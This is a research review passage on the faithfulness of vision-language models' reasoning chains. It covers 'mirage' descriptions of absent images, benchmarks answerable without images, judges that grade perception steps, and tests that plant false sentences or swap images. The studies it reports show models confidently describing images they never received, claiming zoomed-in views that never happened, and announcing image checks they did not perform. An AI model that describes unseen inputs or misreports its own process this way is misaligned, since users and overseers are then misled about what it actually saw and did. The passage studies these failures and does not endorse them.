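A more direct way to find out what a chain carries is to give it to a second reader who can't see the image. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image, $T$ the text and $Y$ the answer. The text is sufficient if

$$P(Y \mid Q, T, V) = P(Y \mid Q, T)$$

In words, once the reader has the text, seeing the image as well would not change the probability of any answer.

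In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a practical version of this test. They prompted a VLM to mark its descriptions of the image separately from its inferences. They then gave the question and only the descriptions to a text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The descriptions passed if this model answered correctly.

In the two-bar example, "blue 38, orange 53" is enough for the reader to answer 15. "The orange bar is much taller" is enough to say which bar is taller, but not by how much. "Just under 40 and just over 50" leaves a range of possible answers. None of these descriptions would help with a question about the width of the bars, so whether a description is sufficient depends on the question.

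A description can also pass the test when it is false, as the readings 48 and 63 would, or when the first model took its answer from the caption instead.

Wang and colleagues compared the blindfolded reader with three human judges on 979 descriptions. A majority of the judges found the text sufficient to answer the question in 65.4% of cases. The reader's results matched the majority's judgment in 86.3% of cases. In 9.2%, the reader failed although the majority considered the text sufficient. In the other 4.5%, it answered correctly from text the majority considered insufficient, perhaps by guessing or using background knowledge.

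They then used the test as a training signal for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Rewarding only correct answers produced 79.7% accuracy on V*. Adding a reward for sufficient descriptions raised this to 83.1%. Accuracy rose to 86.6% when training also changed the penalty for wrong answers, reducing it for descriptions that had passed the test and increasing it for those that had failed. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, all three versions scored about 74%. Better descriptions evidently helped most when the difficulty was in seeing small details.

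Some images are hard to put into words. Wang and colleagues mention mazes as an example, but argue that step-by-step reasoning has to extract separate facts from an image anyway, such as "the slope is positive". This argument is convincing for a chart with two values but less so for a maze, where a list of every wall and opening would be long and error-prone.

In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model couldn't reliably solve from a description of the image. A strong VLM described each image with the question in view, and a second model tried the problem five times from the description alone. The researchers discarded every problem that the second model solved at least three times. On the remaining 1,200, GPT-5.5 still scored 50.2% with an ordinary text chain and the original image. Many of its correct answers probably drew on information that the description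 had missed, although GPT-5.5 may also have been the better reasoner.

The general advantage of edited images seen earlier doesn't appear in these newer results. When GPT-5.5 could request edits and see the results, its score fell to 44.6%. Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 38.7% to 35.7%, while the scores of o3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed by less than a percentage point. Software often carried out the requested edits badly, so the lower scores don't show that correct edits would be useless.

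### Where chains help and where they hurt

If a chain reliably carried the visual information an answer needs, models should rarely do worse with a chain than without one. Jin, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of 22 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on 12 tasks. They asked the 14 models without special reasoning training to answer either directly or after writing a chain.

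| Task | Average change in accuracy with a chain (points) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Questions about several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Drawing a box around a described object | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

Many mathematics problems need only a few facts from the picture, followed by a lot of work that can be done well in text, but counting depends almost entirely on seeing. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given an image of nine objects, wrote a numbered list of seven, and answered 7. This chain may well be faithful, because the answer follows from the list, but it left out two objects.

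Cheng and colleagues found that descriptions helped even on tests of perception, but they made a different comparison. Jin and colleagues compared chains with direct answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared chains containing visual information with chains written under instructions to avoid it. Both results can hold if a chain without visual information does worse than a direct answer and a description recovers some of the loss.

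Jin and colleagues also broke mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions, some that required the image and others that required only the text-based reasoning that followed. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions, and their scores on those questions better predicted success on the full problems. Within the chains, doubts about the reasoning were most common in the middle, while remarks that reconsidered the image became steadily rarer towards the end. Reasoning-trained models reconsidered the image more often than ordinary ones, but they too did so less often as the chain went on.

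### Training a model to do without the extra pictures

Yang and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of intermediate pictures while producing only text. They first trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the teacher, on worked solutions that alternate text and pictures. A second copy, the student, saw the original image but none of the intermediate pictures. It learned to write the same text and to imitate the teacher:

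$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$$

The first term penalises departures from the text of the solution. The second penalises differences between the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities. The third trains the student to attend to the same region as the teacher when an intermediate picture, such as a crop, corresponds to part of the original image.

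On held-out problems of the same kinds, the student scored 75.5%, the teacher 61.2% and the original model 57.6%. The teacher was at a disadvantage because it was trained with intermediate pictures but tested without them. The comparison also lacks a model trained on only the text of the solutions, so we can't tell how much the student gained from imitating the teacher. Yang and colleagues did include that control in a broader set of tests, mostly of perception.

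| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average on the broader tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 57.8 |
| Trained on the text alone | 56.2 |
| Teacher | 54.9 |
| Student without attention matching | 57.1 |
| Full student | 61.8 |

Without attention matching, the student did slightly worse than the original model. Most of the improvement on these tests therefore came from training the student which parts of the original image to attend to. This does not show that its text carried more visual information. Each result also comes from a single training run.

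The student's chains also describe visual steps that never took place. Asked about a distant traffic light, the student wrote that it would generate a zoomed-in view, then that this view showed a red light. The light was red, and a blindfolded reader could have answered correctly from that sentence. But there was no zoomed-in view, and the student had picked up the phrase from the teacher's solutions. Anyone reading the chain would wrongly believe that the student had taken a closer look.

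## Are a chain's statements about the image true?

The student model that described a zoomed-in view had received the original photograph, but models also describe images when they have received none. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about photographs, scans and diagrams without supplying any. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both listed the features that supposedly identified it.

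### Descriptions of images that don't exist

Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for such a response, in which the model describes visual input that doesn't exist and expresses no uncertainty. They measured how often this happens with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to floor plans. Each model received the question without an image and wasn't told that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged the responses, counting each as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt.

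The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* lists 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

The mirage rate, which is how often a model describes an image that isn't there, depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90 to 100% for most models. Models acknowledged the missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through their programming interfaces, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" caused mirages again. This is a harsher test because the line falsely indicates that an image is there. With the same line in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed non-existent medical images of five types, 200 times each. It reported disease,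 including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than normal results.

Asadi and colleagues noticed no difference between the descriptions models write without an image and those they write with one. A detailed, confident description is therefore poor evidence that it is based on an image.

### Right answers without images

Models also answer many benchmark questions correctly without the images. The table shows accuracy without and with images on tests of microscopy (MicroVQA), expert medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) and college-level subjects (MMMU-Pro). These figures are calculated from the counts that Asadi and colleagues report.

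| Accuracy without / with images (%) | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 47.9 / 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 / 63.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 49.6 / 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 / 68.8 | 37.9 / 77.8 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

They report that, across six benchmarks and four models, models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. They also write that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them, but their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, the model scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. Some of the accuracy without images is also luck, since random guessing among MicroVQA's five options would get 20%.

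Even so, these scores make it harder to infer from a model's accuracy that it used the images. A right answer is evidence that the model used the image only if the model would have been less likely to give that answer without it. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 is right only 1.4 times as often with images as without them, so a single right answer is very weak evidence. The images do help, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use them.

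Their chest X-ray experiment shows how well a model can score on an image benchmark using text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations, some of them indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model can't read X-rays, so it relied on patterns it had learned in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written.

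To find questions that models can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate in most categories when asked to guess than when the image was simply left out. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse when guessing in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that a model picks up on more hidden cues when it proceeds as if the image were there. That may be right, but the instruction to guess also asked for a reason for the choice, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. In either case, asking for guesses misses some questions that models can answer without the image.

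The proposed alternative, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. Only about a quarter of each benchmark remained. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because B-Clean keeps the questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The lower score therefore doesn't measure how well the model interprets images.

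### Newer models and missing images

In later tests, results varied widely by model and question. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) asked models about flaws in 950 AI-generated pictures without showing them the pictures, and included "no image was provided" among the options. GPT-5.4 chose that option every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 32.1% of the time. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three open models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, never refused a question whose images were missing. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 such questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting.

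*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87.1% of its correct answers. It kept nearly as many with no image, but then it answered "yes" to only 1.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. The medical results are therefore less bad than they first look, because without an image the model mostly answered that nothing was wrong, which is often correct, rather than reporting disease that wasn't there.

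The most recent models also get some questions right without images. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions about laboratory results. The researchers had already removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text. Accuracy across all the models was still 21.0% without images, compared with 35.5% with them. The researchers prompted the models for an answer, so the test didn't measure how often these models would point out a missing image without that prompt.

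Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to ordinary training. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer, and let $H$ measure how much uncertainty about the answer remains. Compare the best possible model that ignores images with the best possible model that uses them. The difference in their training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignore}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{use}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

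The right-hand side is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the question nearly gives away the answer, this quantity is close to zero, and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't teach the model to decline to answer in those cases.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore added such cases. They first trained models to match questions with the right images, then showed each question with its own image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. Models were supposed to decline to answer in the last three cases. In 15 training runs on 10 models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The remaining mirages were mostly responses to wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's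 X-ray. The training also made models sometimes decline when the image was fine. One model did so on 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the training run.

Separate software can also decline questions for a VLM. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-text matching model to compare the question with the image and withhold the answer if they don't fit. This cut the mirage rate from between 57.3% and 75.0%, depending on the VLM, to 7.5%. The check would not catch a VLM that misreads the right image.

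### Grading visual claims one by one

*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when the right image is present, the output alone doesn't show whether a description came from it. But a reader can still check whether the description is true. Uppaal and colleagues automated this check, using an existing VLM with no special training as the judge.

The judge first writes a detailed description of the image for its own use. It then splits the chain into steps, usually sentences, and labels each one as perception or reasoning. Finally, it marks each perception step as true or false of the image. The score is the unfaithful perception rate, calculated over a whole dataset:

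$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{false perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

If a chart shows a blue bar at 38 and an orange bar at 53, a chain might say "The blue bar is at 48. The orange bar is at 63. The difference is 15." The judge should find two perception steps, both false, so the rate of false perception steps is 100% even though the answer is right.

Uppaal and colleagues also used a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to correct chains as the model wrote them. When the judge found a false perception step, the model rewrote that step under an instruction to stick to the image, with up to three attempts to pass the judge's check. The model then continued from the revised step, and the judge checked what followed. The correction starts at the first false step because later steps may build on it. If the model had corrected the blue bar to 38 but kept the rest of its old chain, the subtraction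 would no longer make sense.

The table gives results for ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three sets of questions about visual details. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the chains.

| Test | False perception steps, before → after (%) | Accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |

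ThinkLite-VL made its fewest false statements on MMVP, where its answers were also least accurate. Correcting false steps didn't always improve accuracy either. For another 7-billion-parameter model, OpenVLThinker, correction reduced false steps on MMVP from 11.8% to 2.3%, but accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.7%.

Of the 5,532 flagged steps, the model fixed 2,096 on the first attempt and another 1,219 on the second or third. The remaining 2,217, or 40%, never passed the detector. Uppaal and colleagues think the model lacked the visual knowledge to describe these parts of the image correctly. That seems plausible, since prompting a model to try again doesn't help if it can't recognize the object.

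### Agreement with human judges

Uppaal and colleagues compared several model judges with two human annotators on 300 of ThinkLite-VL's chains. They measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and near 0 when there is none, and treated values above 0.6 as acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.93 on identifying perception steps and 0.69 on identifying the false ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.94 and 0.66, and LLaVA-NeXT, an older open model, scored only 0.54 and 0.45.

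It is evidently much easier to judge whether a sentence describes the image than whether the description is correct. On the second task, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on false steps was 0.82 for questions from MMMU, a set of college-level problems, but 0.56 for school science questions, which is below the researchers' threshold. Asking the judge to justify its labels lowered the overall figure from 0.69 to 0.65.

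Even 0.69 may overstate the judge's agreement with people, because the comparison used only the number of false steps in each chain, not which steps were false. Suppose a person marks only the second sentence of a chain as false and Claude marks only the fourth. Both report one false step, so they agree perfectly on this measure. Counting false steps may be good enough for estimating an average rate, but the correction procedure has to find the particular sentence that is wrong. The annotators were the researchers themselves, so they knew exactly what the labels meant, and less experienced people might have agreed less.

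In another test, the detector scored much higher at finding false steps, with an F1 score of 97.8 out of 100 (F1 combines missed errors and false alarms). The reference labels came from Claude Sonnet 4, so the score measures agreement between two Claude models, which could make the same mistakes.

### Finding the difference between two images

*SPD-Faith Bench* avoids much of this problem by altering photographs and recording the changes. In each of its 3,000 image pairs, software has recoloured, moved or removed an object, and people have checked the result. The model has to describe what is different. Language habits might lead a model to guess that a banana is yellow, but they are little help in working out that a chair is missing from the second picture.

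One test uses separate questions about whether the two pictures are the same and whether they are different. Answering yes to both is a contradiction. GPT-4o did this on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 16.5% to 37.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% to 12.2%. Greater consistency didn't mean greater accuracy here, because the model contradicted itself less by missing the difference more often and answering that the pictures were the same.

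Another test checks whether the differences a model describes are real. It uses 1,000 pairs with two to five changes each. The model first gives a number of differences, and the next prompt asks it to find that many. GPT-4o then compares each description with the recorded changes. GLM-4.5V did best of the 12 models, with 58.3% of its descriptions matching a real change. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.4%, GPT-4o 39.3% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 29.5%. The follow-up prompt may lead models to invent differences, because it asks a model that answered "four" for four differences even if it can find only two.

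The paper divides the failures into two types. In *perceptual blindness*, the model pays little attention to the changed region and guesses. In *perception-reasoning dissociation*, it attends to the right region but describes the change incorrectly. The paper calls the second type "seeing but lying" and supports this with GLM-4.5V's scores of 92.5% for detecting differences and 58.3% for describing them. That label is too strong, because a model can notice that something has changed without identifying what, and it can attend to the right object but misperceive its colour. Some of these cases may be ordinary misperception.

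The researchers also looked inside the model for a cause. Each layer has an attention part, followed by a feed-forward part that transforms each vector separately. The researchers compared the vectors before and after each part using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Attention changed the vectors by similar amounts in faithful and unfaithful cases, but the feed-forward part changed them much more in unfaithful cases. The researchers suspect the feed-forward part was replacing weak visual evidence with associations learned in training. This fits the measurements, but so would other explanations, since a difference between the groups doesn't show what caused the false statements.

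Their remedy, SAGE, needs no retraining and makes three changes while the model writes. It increases attention to the image. It reduces the feed-forward part's contribution to 90% when that part and attention push the vector in conflicting directions. Finally, it hides the region that seems most relevant and runs the model again on this masked image. If $L$ is the score of a possible next token with the full image and $L_{\text{masked}}$ its score with the region hidden, the new score is

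$$L_{\text{new}} = L + 0.5 \cdot \max(0,\ L - L_{\text{masked}})$$

This favours tokens that depend on the hidden region. If the image shows a red chair, hiding the chair should make the word "red" less likely, so SAGE raises that word's score. It doesn't raise the score of a word that is just as likely with the region hidden.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SAGE raised the share of descriptions that matched a real change from 29.5% to 33.7%. It outperformed the five other methods in the comparison, but about two thirds of the descriptions were still wrong. If too little attention and an overactive feed-forward part were the main causes of these errors, the improvement might have been larger.

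### Checking that the objects exist

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, replace the VLM judge with narrower tools. A language model lists the objects mentioned in each step. One vision model estimates the probability that an object is somewhere in the image, $c_p$, and another tries to locate it and reports its confidence, $c_g$. The two are combined as

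$$c = 0.7\,c_p + 0.3\,c_g$$

An object scores 1 if $c$ is above 0.6 and 0 if it is below 0.4. Otherwise it scores $c$. For example, an object with $c_p = 0.3$ and $c_g = 0.7$ scores 0.42. A step's score is the average over its objects, and a chain's score is the average over its steps.

The same tools then help the model correct itself. The model writes a complete chain, the tools check every object in it, and the model writes a new chain with the results in its prompt and an instruction to use only objects that exist. This is the algorithm Li and colleagues give, although they describe it as checking each step before it enters the chain. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 58.9%. Accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, rose from 70.1% to 74.5%, though it barely changed for the two other models. The time per RealWorldQA question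 tripled, from 4.7 to 14.0 seconds.

The higher grounding score is weak evidence of truer chains, because the tools that grade the new chain also supplied the list of objects for the model to mention. If the tools wrongly list a dog, the model can write about the dog and get a full score. Li and colleagues had 25 people check the lists of objects, and 99.4% of the entries appeared in the text. But this doesn't show whether the objects appear in the images, and they did no large-scale human check of the scores.

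The method also checks only whether objects exist. In one of the paper's examples, a model describes a black bicycle as yellow, and the statement passes because the bicycle is in the image.

### When the judge misreads the image too

A judge that looks at the image can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it is judging. Suppose a model makes 1,000 visual claims and 100 are false. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the model, flags 90 of the false claims and 90 of the 900 true ones. Half of its flags are mistaken, and a correction procedure that relies on them will have the model rewrite 90 correct statements. But the two models' mistakes may not be independent. If small print or overlapping objects mislead both in the same way, the judge could approve all 100 false claims.

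When Uppaal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B instead of Claude as the detector, false steps on MMVP still fell from 8.4% to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%, possibly because the detector flagged correct steps as false. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also comes from the same family as ThinkLite-VL, so the two are more likely to make the same mistakes. A detector from another family is probably safer, but its errors can still overlap with the model's when the image is hard to read.

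Human judgments are not a perfect standard either. Ahmed and colleagues had two annotators check responses to blank and wrong images. The annotators disagreed on 13 of 140 cases with blank images, but on 46 of 140 with wrong images of the same kind, where it can be unclear whether the image happens to support the answer.

The best solution is a record of the image's contents that doesn't depend on anyone looking at the image. The edits in *SPD-Faith Bench* provide one, so GPT-4o mainly has to compare a description with a list. It can still make mistakes, but it doesn't have to spot the missing chair itself. A chart made from a spreadsheet is even easier to check, because a program can compare "the orange bar is at 63" with the 53 in the spreadsheet. Most photographs have no such record, so checking a chain about them still means trusting someone's reading of the image.

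## Does the model check its own statements against the image?

A VLM that has misdescribed an image could still compare its statement with the image before reasoning further from it, and chains often contain remarks such as "let me check the figure again". Researchers test whether the model does check by planting a false statement in the chain, or by changing the image after the model has described it, and then seeing whether the answer agrees with the text or the image.

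### One false sentence

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) began a model's chain of thought with a false sentence, in place of the model's own first sentence, and let the model continue. In one example, the photograph shows a tennis player in black shorts, the question asks what colour the shorts are, and the planted sentence is "The tennis player's shorts are blue."

The test used 1,000 questions about everyday photographs, 1,000 about charts, and 1,000 competition maths problems turned into page images. The false sentence misstates one plotted value on a chart, or one printed quantity in a maths problem. Each false sentence implies a particular wrong answer. For example, two bars on one chart add up to 0.46, but the false sentence implies a sum of 0.57. The model *recovers* if it gives the right answer anyway, and *adopts* the claim if it gives the implied wrong one.

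Inserting a sentence at the start of a model's chain might disrupt the model whatever the sentence says, so the researchers also ran every item with no inserted sentence, with a true one, and with a neutral one ("Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question"). For each model, they counted only the items it answered correctly both with no sentence and with the true one. On other items, a wrong answer might only mean that the model couldn't make out the shorts or do the sum.

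They tested ten open reasoning-trained models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The table shows results for six of them and the average for all ten. The last column shows results when a written description replaces the photograph.

| Recovery from a false sentence (%) | Photographs | Charts | Maths | Photographs described in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 84.0 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.7 | 80.8 | 92.3 | 96 |
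| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.0 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 52 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.0 | 57.4 | 84.5 | 95 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 61.6 | 88 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16.2 | 38.7 | 50.7 | 61 |
| Average of all ten | 49.8 | 69.1 | 77.6 | 86 |

With the neutral sentence, the models still got 94% to 96% of the counted items right on average, so the false content caused the drop in accuracy. On photographs, they adopted the false claim 46% of the time.

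Poor image recognition doesn't explain these failures. When a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.99 without the inserted sentence, average recovery on photographs was still only 47.5%, although some models had just a few dozen such items. Lyu and colleagues suggest that recovery is higher on charts and maths because a false number contradicts other evidence printed in the image, whereas in a photograph blue shorts are as plausible as black ones.

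The same models did much better when the evidence came as text instead of an image. The gap was 35.5 points on photographs but only about 9 on charts and maths. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a model given a description that mentions black shorts doesn't have to recognise them in the image. Of 500 audited descriptions, 110 had originally left out the attribute in question. The researchers had added a clause stating it, which probably made it conspicuous. On the other 390, the gap was still 30.5 points.

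Models may also reason less about images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models wrote out their reasoning at length far less often when a text problem was shown as an image, and so missed more arithmetic errors. This might explain part of the gap on maths, but probably not the much larger gap on photographs.

### Wording, position and size

Models are evidently less likely to correct a false sentence when it starts with a claim to have looked at the image. Lyu and colleagues tested ten models on three kinds of task, and when they added "Looking at the image" to the front of the false sentence, recovery fell in 28 of the 30 combinations. For Qwen3.6-35B on maths, it dropped from 85% to 43%.

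Moving the sentence from the chain to the user's prompt had opposite effects on different models. On photographs, the recovery rate rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL and from 15% to 62% for ERNIE, but fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma. A model's resistance to misleading prompts is therefore weak evidence of whether it corrects its own chain.

Larger models did somewhat better. On photographs, Qwen3.5 models recovered 14% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 37% with both 4 and 9 billion, and 50% with 35 billion. The largest model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. With text instead of the photograph, even the 4-billion-parameter model recovered 89% of the time.

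### Swapping the picture

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, kept the model's own chain unchanged and changed the image. They made 800 pairs of similar images in which one altered detail changes the answer. In one pair, an angle of 60° becomes 50°, so the supplementary angle changes from 120° to 130°.

The model first writes a full chain of thought about one picture. The researchers then replace that picture with the other one and add a sentence to the chain stating that the model will check the figure again. The model continues the chain with the new picture in its input, and its answer counts as correct only if it fits the new picture.

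The table compares ordinary "Instruct" models with "Thinking" versions trained to reason. In the last column, the user sends a new message asking the model to check.

| Accuracy (%) | No swap | Swap, model announces a check | Swap, user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
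| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

All 15 models in the study lost accuracy, and in every family except the oldest, Qwen2.5-VL, the reasoning-trained version lost far more than the ordinary one. Long chains are part of the reason. When the researchers kept only the first quarter of the 235B Thinking model's chain, its accuracy was about 67%, compared with 34% when they kept all of it. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that larger models do no better holds for the Thinking versions here, but the larger Instruct model did much better after the swap than the smaller one.

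The user's message restored nearly all of the 235B Thinking model's accuracy, even though the old chain was still there. So the model could detect the new detail and override the old text. Inserting the markers that begin a new user turn, without a message, barely helped (37.9%). A warning inside the chain that the image didn't match helped somewhat more (47.8%).

Pictures don't normally change halfway through an answer, so a model has little reason to expect it. But the test does show that a remark like "let me check the figure again" isn't evidence that the model checked it. In ordinary use, 87% to 97% of these models' chains contained such remarks, though the Instruct models needed a prompt to produce them. When the researchers swapped the picture at a remark the model had written itself, accuracy was about the same or lower.

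### Inserted sentences and real mistakes

The model may recover from its own mistakes less often than Lyu and colleagues' figures for inserted false sentences suggest. They counted only items the model could solve, so it had good visual evidence against the inserted sentence. Its own mistakes probably occur more often where the image is hard to read, and a second look may then repeat the error. But its own mistakes may also be easier to correct, because they may come with signs of doubt or follow correct statements that conflict with them. A flat false statement inserted at the start of the chain has no such signs and no earlier statements to conflict with.

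Where an error appears in the reasoning probably does not determine whether the model catches it. *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) inserted errors at different stages of the reasoning, and the models mostly carried them forward.

The best evidence on real mistakes comes from *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The study collected wrong answers that four Qwen3-VL models had given to ordinary benchmark questions and had the models try again. The models corrected 21% to 42% of their mistakes when the wrong chain was still in the context, compared with 46% to 61% when it was removed. Some corrections in both conditions were due to the luck of a second attempt, but keeping the old chain made the models worse at fixing their own errors, as the results with inserted sentences would suggest.

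Fan and colleagues also used the swapped pictures to find out which part of a chain leads to wrong answers. Across 16 models, deleting the chain's observations and deductions raised the rate of correct answers by 44 points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting only the stated final answer had little effect. The models apparently reused the old evidence and did not just repeat the old conclusion.

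Even a corrected answer could be fragile. The researchers took cases where the model had switched to the right answer, deleted the supporting evidence from its new text, and left the picture in place. The model returned to its old wrong answer in 69% of these cases. Models that never had the old chain gave that answer only 7% of the time after the same deletion.

### Reinforcement learning and closed models

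Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The questions were mostly about counting and spatial relations. A misleading caption in the prompt or a wrong opening to the chain of thought lowered accuracy substantially. Adding "but I think" after the wrong opening restored some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the models still had the visual information.

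Some models often answered correctly despite a wrong opening, even though their chain argued for a different answer. The models whose accuracy held up best had the most of these mismatches. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the chain and the answer, which is weaker than causal faithfulness, but a mismatch is still a problem for anyone relying on the chain.

As Zhao, Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy rose but agreement between its chain of thought and its answer generally declined. Adding correct and misleading captions and chain openings to the training questions made the model much more resistant to misleading captions, but helped less with wrong openings. Rewarding agreement kept it from declining. When they combined the two methods, the model learned to follow the helpful captions and openings instead of working out which ones were true.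 Results also varied widely between repeated runs, so small differences between the methods mean little.

Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy than the open models, and their reasoning chains agreed with their answers more often. They still made some odd errors. For example, one model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a misleading caption.

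The captions give a fair comparison because every model received them in the prompt. The wrong openings don't give a fair comparison, because outsiders can't write the start of a closed model's chain. For closed models, the researchers instead put the wrong reasoning in the prompt and told the model to begin with it. In earlier tests by Lyu and colleagues, moving a false sentence from the chain to the prompt changed recovery by more than 40 points in either direction for some models. The evidence that closed models resist misleading prompts is therefore fairly good, but we know much less about whether they correct their own chains.

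### Is the model no longer looking?

Fading attention to the image is a plausible cause, since *SPD-Faith Bench* found that the image's share of attention fell as the chain went on. Shi and colleagues found that attention to the image rose much less when a model announced a check than when a user requested one. They also doubled the attention weights on the image while the model continued after a swap. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the Instruct version. Because changing the attention changed the answers, this is good evidence that too little attention caused some of the failures. But both models remained well below their accuracy without a swap.

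Lyu and colleagues tested four models on three kinds of task, comparing attention in runs where the model recovered from the false claim with attention in runs where it adopted the claim. They found no clear difference in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, attention to the image was 30% to 36% higher in the runs where the model recovered.

The models usually attended to the right part of the image even when they adopted a false claim. For photographs with a known object position, MiMo-VL-7B gave the object 3.9 times as much attention, relative to its area, as the rest of the image in runs where it adopted the claim, and 3.8 times as much in runs where it recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, the ratios were 1.5 and 3.1, so attention may matter more in that model.

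Few of the adopted runs showed any sign that the model had compared the claim with the image. Two AI models labelled a sample of 3,000 chains; one found that 2% of the adopted runs mentioned a conflict, and the other found 7%. The model may still have checked without saying so, because in more than half of the successful recoveries it also used the true fact without mentioning a conflict.

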